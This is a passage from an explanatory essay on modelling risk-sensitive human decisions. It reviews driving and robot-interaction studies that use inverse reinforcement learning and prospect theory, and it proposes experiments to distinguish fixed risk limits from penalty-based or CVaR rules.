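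With more than two outcomes, each observed action removes part of the set of possible probability distributions, and a linear program finds the boundary of the part to remove. The driver is risk-neutral if the set shrinks to just the true probabilities, and plans for the worst case if it still includes every distribution.

Costs and probabilities appear only as products, so if both the cost function and the risk measure are unknown, a high cost cannot be distinguished from a high probability. Once the leader moves, the outcome is briefly certain, and the driver's reaction depends only on the costs. Majumdar and colleagues therefore estimate the costs from these reactions, and the risk measure from the driver's preparations before each move.

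### Following an erratic driver

Majumdar and colleagues had ten people use a joystick to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the lead car's speed or direction could change at random, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next possible change. One participant dropped well back just before each possible change and then closed up again, while another stayed close throughout.

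The researchers fitted their risk-sensitive model to one minute of each person's driving, tested it on another minute, and compared it with a risk-neutral model that used the leader's true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars more accurately for eight of the ten people, and for one of them its error was about 30% lower (3.9 against 5.7). For another participant its error was about twice as large (11.6 against 5.6), because the method had ruled out almost nothing and so predicted worst-case driving. This failure nearly cancels the gains elsewhere, leaving an average error across all ten people of 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one.

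*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it on ten people in a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader now carried on, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. In the model, drivers look two moves ahead and apply their risk measure afresh at each one, as in nested CVaR.

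This time, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better for every participant. The improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22%, averaged about 11%, and was largest for the most cautious drivers. Singh and colleagues also tested the model on a minute of driving not used for fitting, so the extra parameters alone cannot explain the improvement. Still, the improvement is modest, and the test used the same road and the same kind of leader. The fits also do not show that drivers use a nested rule, because the comparison included no other form of risk-sensitive planning.

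The comparison also put the risk-neutral model at a disadvantage, because it had to use the leader's true probabilities, which the participants had not been told. Singh and colleagues describe a cautious driver whose inferred set gave braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85, a range that excludes the true probability of 0.3. A person who knew the odds and was only being cautious would have a set that includes the true probabilities, as the set for CVaR always does. This driver may have expected the leader to brake more often than it did. Shen and Dayan faced the same problem with their timid mice. A fairer test would compare the risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that estimates each driver's beliefs.

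### Robots that expect people to be cautious

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses cumulative prospect theory to help robots predict what people will do. Its baseline is the noisy-rational model common in robotics, in which a person usually takes the action with the best average reward but sometimes errs. The model gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\theta R}$, where $R$ is the action's average reward and $\theta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action.

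In a survey by Kwon and colleagues, thirty people recruited online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fee for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how they described that chance, and whether there was a time limit. Most people chose to stop in every condition, although accelerating was better on average when the chance of a red light was 5%. A prospect-theory model predicted choices significantly better than a baseline model at 5%, and the two were equally accurate at 95%. Overall, the prospect-theory model's average score on a logarithmic measure of prediction error was −5.7, compared with −3.3 for the baseline (lower is better).

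In another task, people and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower, and the prospect-theory model scored −8.7, compared with −1.3 for the other model. In a laboratory study, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. They finished significantly faster with the robot that used prospect theory, because the other robot kept reaching for cups they wanted.

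The prediction scores are weak evidence for prospect theory. With two options, the noisy-rational model can never give the option with the lower average more than a 50% chance, so it must fail whenever most people prefer that option. Any model that can reverse the ranking will beat it. Kwon and colleagues also describe measuring accuracy on the same choices they used to fit the models, which can favour prospect theory because it has several more adjustable parameters. They acknowledge the danger of overfitting when data are scarce. The laboratory study is better evidence that predicting caution is useful, though a robot that always expected people to choose the stable tower would have had the same advantage. Both tasks involve a single choice, so they do not test how people plan ahead.

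### Caution, or a private cost of crashing

A dislike of collapses could also explain why people build the stable tower. The unstable one gains only one more point on average. If a person finds each collapse as unpleasant as losing 2 points, the unstable tower is worth 21 − 0.8 × 2 = 19.4 points to them, compared with 20 for the stable one, so they should build the stable tower even if they have no aversion to risk. The same is true if a collapse feels as bad as losing any amount above 1.25 points. Likewise, a person who stops at the yellow light may think that running a red light is worse than the $500 ticket.

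The same doubt applies to the driver who leaves a 4-metre gap when the leader brakes 10% of the time. The observer inferred that this driver plans as if the probability of braking were 0.4. But a risk-neutral driver who knows the true odds and gives being too close six times the weight would minimise $0.9\,g^2 + 0.1 \times 6\,(10-g)^2$, and the best gap is again 4 metres. An observer could not tell the two drivers apart from their gaps in this situation. If the cautious driver's rule were the fixed penalty on failure described earlier, the two would choose alike in every situation.

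For other rules, changing the odds can distinguish the drivers. At the original odds, the driver with the sixfold cost and a driver who uses CVaR at α = 0.25 both leave a gap of 4 metres. If the leader brakes 20% of the time instead, the first driver leaves 6 metres and the second leaves 5. This comparison works only if the private cost stays the same when the odds change. The researchers could not make it in either driving game because the leader's probabilities were fixed.

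The driving studies can partly distinguish a strong dislike of closeness from caution about uncertain events, because drivers' preparation can be separated from their reaction. A driver who minds closeness six times as much should also brake harder once the leader has braked, whereas a driver who is merely cautious about uncertain events need not. However, this shows how much a driver minds a crash only if the driver comes close to one. People who always keep a long gap rarely do, and they are the ones whose caution needs explaining.

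Singh and colleagues argue that changing the costs is not enough to explain their data. For one cautious driver, the risk-neutral model put about two and a half times as much weight on near-contact with the car ahead as the risk-sensitive model did, yet predicted the gap between the cars about 13% less accurately. This rules out the version of the private-cost explanation in which the driver simply puts more weight on near-contact. But that term applied only when the cars were less than 2.5 metres apart, so no weight on it can reproduce the cost curve of a driver who starts to worry at 10 metres.

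*Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* describes an experiment in which people chose between risky movements at ground level and on a raised platform. The researchers expected people to be more cautious at height, and suggested that they might value the rewards less or give more weight to the chance of a fall. A fall from height is also more harmful, so even a risk-neutral person should become more careful, and greater caution alone would not show that people are risk-sensitive.

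## How a direct test could tell the rules apart

A driver with a risk limit and a driver who dreads crashing may keep the same distance from the car ahead. An experiment could tell them apart by increasing the reward for taking the risk. Their behaviour should then differ, because a large enough reward would outweigh the second driver's dread but would not change the first driver's limit.

### One gamble at two payoffs

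Suppose a participant in a laboratory game chooses between a safe option worth 6 points and a risky option worth 10. The risky option fails with a stated probability $p$, and each failure costs 50 points. The experimenter varies $p$ and finds the switching point, the highest failure probability at which the participant still takes the risk.

A participant with a risk limit of 0.05 takes the risky option as long as the probability of failure, $p$, is at most 0.05. One who follows the weighted rule and assigns failure a penalty of 50 takes it when $10 - 50p > 6$, or $p < 0.08$. The experimenter then raises the risky payoff from 10 to 20. The first participant's limit stays at 0.05, but the second now takes the risk when $20 - 50p > 6$, or $p < 0.28$.

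At a price of $c$, the two switching points are $4/c$ and $14/c$. The second is always 3.5 times the first, so the experimenter does not need to know the participant's private price in advance. Under a fixed limit, the two points are equal.

The test needs more than one payoff, because people misjudge probabilities and make mistakes, which blurs the sharp jump expected at a limit into a slope. Suppose one participant has a limit of 8%, another has a price of 50, and both misjudge each probability with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At a payoff of 10, both take the risk about 84% of the time when $p$ is 6%, half the time at 8% and 16% of the time at 10%, so their curves are identical. At a payoff of 20, the first participant's curve stays centred on 8%, while the second's moves to 28%, a shift of ten standard deviations that moderate noise can't hide.

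The shift would be smaller if each extra point mattered less to people than the last. With logarithmic utility for the payoffs, and the weight on failure set to keep the first switching point at 8%, the second would be about 19%. A third payoff would help detect a mixed rule. Someone who gives failure a weight of 50 but never accepts more than a 20% chance of it would switch at 8%, 20% and 20% for payoffs of 10, 20 and 40, whereas the plain weighted rule gives 8%, 28% and 68%.

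A participant who refuses every risk would also show no shift. To tell this person from one with a limit of 5%, the experimenter could offer 10 points with a 1% chance of failure against 11 points with a 4% chance. The person with the limit should take the 11 points, because both options are within it. The person who avoids all risk should take the 10, as should someone who counts a failure as a loss of 50 points.

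### The nearest existing evidence

Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that some harms can be traded off against reward, while others, such as severe tissue damage, are better treated as fixed bounds. They call the distinction "likely to matter psychologically", but cite no experiment that tests it.

Surveys of patients come closest. Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, surveyed 176 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each made eight choices between hypothetical treatments for a friend with the disease. The treatments offered 3, 5 or 10 years without a relapse, and carried a risk of death of 0, 1, 5 or 10% in the first three months. The researchers sorted the respondents into three groups:

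- About 65% traded risk against benefit. For two more years without a relapse, with minor limits on daily activities, they would accept up to an 8% risk of death.
- Another 28% would not accept any increase in the risk of death, whatever the benefit.
- The remaining 7% answered in a way that revealed no preferences.

In the statistical model, the second group minimises the risk of death and ignores everything else, which is the weighted rule at ξ = 0. This group resembles people with a limit, but a patient with a limit of 5% would ignore the difference between a 1% and a 5% risk and choose by the benefits. The model had no group for such patients. Sutphin and colleagues also accept that some people may have picked the lower risk to save effort.

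In other surveys, patients accept more risk for more benefit, which seems to support a rule that trades risk against benefit. In *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, respondents would accept a 0.7% risk of cancer for a 20-point rise in the chance of remission and 1.5% for a 40-point rise. In *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer*, respondents would accept a 40% risk of serious side effects for one extra year free of disease and 72% for two.

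The usual calculation of "maximum acceptable risk" assumes that people trade risk against benefit. *A discrete choice experiment to explore patients' willingness to risk disease relapse* found that each percentage point of relapse risk lowered the fitted utility by 0.0245, and getting rid of some nausea raised it by 0.7997. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a maximum acceptable risk of 32.6 points. Any benefit with twice the utility would get twice the acceptable risk, even if every respondent had a fixed limit. To detect such a limit, researchers would need to estimate the risk at which respondents change their choice separately for each level of benefit.

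In *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for inherited metabolic disorders, researchers varied the risk of the more beneficial treatment until the respondent switched to the alternative. Repeating the procedure with a second, larger benefit would test whether respondents set a fixed limit on risk or weigh risk against benefit.

Some evidence from money gambles counts against risk limits as a general habit. *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) tested rules in which people compare gambles one feature at a time and stop at the first difference that exceeds a threshold. Under such rules, once one feature has decided the choice, no change in the others can reverse it. A risk limit works the same way for options above the limit. In four studies, people systematically violated predictions of this kind. Most combined several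 features, and few fitted any rule in the family. But Birnbaum's thresholds apply to differences between two gambles, not to the chance of a disaster, so people might trade freely between prizes of $40 and $100 and still have a limit on the risk of death.

### Further changes to the gamble

The two-payoff test distinguishes a limit on risk from a penalty for it, but CVaR, exponential utility and prospect theory also predict that the switching point rises with the payoff. The table shows what other changes to the same gamble would do. It assumes CVaR with α = 0.5, exponential utility with β = 0.02, and prospect theory with a reference point of zero and the typical values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. The penalty of 50 in the weighted rule is the number of points lost.

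| Change to the gamble | Risk limit | Weighted rule | CVaR | Exponential utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (6 against 10) | 5% | 8% | 4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Risky payoff of 20 | 5% | 28% | 14% | 19% | 6% |
| All payoffs and losses doubled | 5% | 8% | 4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| A 10% chance of an extra 100 points | 5% | 28% | 4% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Failure ends the game but costs no points | 5% | takes any risk | takes any risk | takes any risk | takes any risk |
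| Failure needs two separate pieces of bad luck | 5% | 8% | 4%, or 2% if nested | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Free forecast before the choice | may refuse it | accepts it | may refuse it | accepts it | may refuse it |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare, because both changes add 10 points to the average payoff. A person with a limit responds to neither change, while a person who follows the weighted rule responds equally to both. A person who follows CVaR responds only to the higher ordinary payoff, because the bonus falls outside the worst half of outcomes. Exponential utility favors the higher ordinary payoff over the bonus, while prospect theory favors the bonus because it gives extra weight to a rare large gain.

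A switching point that rises clearly with the payoff would therefore count against a fixed limit. A response to the bonus would count against CVaR, unless α is above 0.9. If doubling every amount had no effect, that would count against exponential utility. Prospect theory is harder to refute, because different parameters predict different shifts. Experimenters should estimate each person's parameters from other gambles and use them to predict these choices in advance.

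Unequal responses to the two payoffs would not rule out the weighted rule either, because a curved utility for points could explain them. Refusing a free forecast would be stronger evidence against the rule, since no one who maximises expected utility gains by refusing information. A person with a limit may refuse the forecast, as in the storm example, and so may someone who applies CVaR again after the forecast. Participants might also refuse because they dislike bad news. To check for this, the experimenter could offer the same forecast after the choice, when it can no longer affect what they do.

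In the fifth row, failure no longer reduces expected earnings. The experimenter would end the game after a failure but pay the participant the average earnings for the remaining rounds. Participants would also have to stay until the usual finishing time, or some would fail on purpose to go home early. Rules based only on points would then give no reason to avoid failure. If a participant still avoids it, they may have a limit or a private dislike of failing. A dislike worth 20 points would put the switching point at 20% for a payoff of 10 and 70% for a payoff of 20, so the two-payoff test would again distinguish a dislike from a limit.

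The risk can be split over stages in two ways. In the table, the game ends in failure only if two chance events both go wrong, so a total risk of 2% requires a probability of about 14% for each. Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 doubles both probabilities, raising the effective total to 8%. The other rules give the same answer as for a single event, provided the participant multiplies the probabilities correctly.

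Alternatively, a failure at any one stage could end the game. Nested CVaR hardly changes in this case, but the design would show whether a person's limit covers each stage or the whole game. Someone who accepts a 5% risk of failure at each of four stages accepts about 18.5% in total, but might not realise it. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes an experiment in which people could fly a drone for up to eight rounds, with a risk of a crash in each. It suggests that people who focus on the small risk per round may underestimate the total. The experimenter could tell half of the participants the total risk. If they became more cautious than the others, miscalculation would explain at least part of the difference.

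### A grid with a lava pit

Gagne and Dayan proposed a grid game to distinguish the three forms of CVaR. A player starts in the top left corner and moves left or right. A player who leaves the grid on the right reaches the goal and earns 3, while one who leaves on the left quits and loses 2. Any move may slip downwards, and a player who falls off the bottom lands in a lava pit and loses 15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip as moves to the left.

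At α = 0.18, the best policy under each form is different:

- A precommitted player heads for the goal from every square, even just above the lava.
- A fixed player sets out for the goal but turns back to quit after slipping to a lower row.
- A nested player quits from the start.

A risk-neutral player might also head for the goal from every square, so persistence alone does not show that a player is using precommitted CVaR. Gagne and Dayan point out that a precommitted player who began in the bottom row with α = 0.18 would try to quit, but would head for the goal after slipping there from the top, because each slip raises α. Experimenters could therefore start some rounds in the bottom row, since only the precommitted player should behave differently in the same square depending on how they got there.

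The three forms make different predictions only in a middle range of α. Under all three, a much more cautious player quits and a much bolder one heads for the goal. So the experimenter would have to adjust the size of the losses for each person until that person was close to quitting.

Gagne and Dayan also suggest selling players insurance at the start against one or more slips. The price a player is willing to pay shows how bad they expect a slip to be, and the experimenter can compare it with what they do after one. Gagne and Dayan expect players to abandon an early plan more readily when previous results seem final, based on Alex Imas's finding that people take more risk after a loss only if the loss is not yet settled. An experimenter could test this prediction by settling players' accounts halfway across the grid.

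A player's route can also help tell the rules apart. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a second grid, where the player starts in the bottom left corner and has to get around a lava pit along the bottom row. A nested player goes straight to the top before crossing, while a precommitted player takes more risk near the start, then moves further from the pit after surviving the early danger.

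The same paper considers a series of rounds in which a player wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.15, a single round is worth −0.33 under every form. Four rounds are worth about 1.25 to a player who evaluates the total, because several losses are unlikely, but −1.33 to a nested player, who counts the −0.33 four times. An experimenter could ask what people would pay to play one round or four. Gagne and Dayan predict that encouraging people to consider the whole series would make them less cautious.

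Adding the balloon task would make the test stricter. Sui and colleagues found that precommitted CVaR is more cautious than nested CVaR in that task, whereas it is less cautious in the first grid. A model should be able to predict each person's choices in both tasks with a single value of α.

### Checking the analysis on simulated people

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check whether their analysis can tell the rules apart. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) explain how to do this with simulated data. For model recovery, the researchers simulate many participants who follow each rule, add realistic noise, fit every rule to each simulated participant's data, and count how often the rule that generated the data fits best.

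With a single payoff of 10, this check would show that a limit of 8% and a price of 50 produce the same choices, so the analysis could only guess between them. Adding the payoff of 20 should make it possible to separate them. The simulations would also show how many choices each participant has to make, and which flexible model, such as prospect theory, is most likely to produce the same choices as the others.

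A best fit can be unreliable even when the recovery rate is high. In an example from Wilson and Collins, the analysis always recovers one model, but it also selects that model for so many data sets generated by other models that a best fit is correct only 54% of the time. It recovers another model in 30% of cases, yet a best fit for that model is correct 97% of the time. The reliability of a best fit also depends on how common each rule is. Suppose the analysis correctly identifies 60% of people with a limit and misclassifies 2% of people with a price as having a limit. If the two types are equally common, a person classified as having a limit has a 97% chance of having one. If only one person in ten has a limit, the chance falls to 77%.

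The best-fitting model may also be wrong, since it only has to fit better than its rivals. Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin argued in 2017 that researchers should simulate the fitted models and reject any that cannot reproduce the behaviour being studied, which here is the change in the switching point. If the participants' switching point moves from 8% to 25% and the best-fitting model's moves only from 8% to 12%, the model fails this test.

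The analysis also has to treat each participant separately. If half the participants have a limit of 5% and the other half count a failure as a loss of 50 points, the average switching point rises from 6.5% to 16.5%. This average resembles that of people who trade risk for reward but care less and less about extra points, although nobody in the group values points this way. Researchers could adapt Sutphin and colleagues' method of sorting respondents into groups, adding a group for people who have a limit above zero.

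Finally, participants need to know and believe the odds. Shen and Dayan could not separate caution from pessimism in their mice because nobody could tell the animals how dangerous the object was. Human participants can read the probabilities but may still misunderstand or doubt them. Sutphin and colleagues explained risks with pictures, but only 57% of their respondents answered all eight comprehension questions correctly. An experimenter should also ask participants how likely they think failure is and use these answers in the analysis.

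### Stakes that a laboratory cannot use

No ethics committee would allow an experiment in which failure meant serious injury or financial ruin. Gagne and Dayan describe the stakes in the two-step task as "extremely low", and losing 50 points is not much worse. If people have limits only for severe harms, they could trade points for risk throughout the experiment and still refuse to make such trades when their lives were at risk. A large shift in the switching point would therefore be evidence against a limit on the risk of losing points, but it wouldn't rule out a limit on the risk of death.

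Surveys can ask about risks of death, but the choices are hypothetical. The patients in Sutphin and colleagues' study knew the disease well, but they were choosing for an imaginary friend and would not bear the consequences. People may find it easier to call a risk unacceptable in a survey than to refuse a treatment they need.

Experimenters could partly close this gap by making failure gradually worse, from losing points to hearing an unpleasant noise or receiving a painful but harmless shock, with consent and the right to stop. Under the weighted rule, a worse failure carries a larger penalty, which lowers both switching points, but the second should remain about 3.5 times the first, or about 2.4 times with logarithmic utility. If the ratio fell towards 1 as failure became more unpleasant, people would be moving from weighing failure against the payoff towards applying a limit. A survey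 could extend the series to injury and death by asking the same two-payoff questions. A steady trend across the real and hypothetical stakes would be better evidence than either alone, though it would still depend on honest answers about dangers people have never faced.
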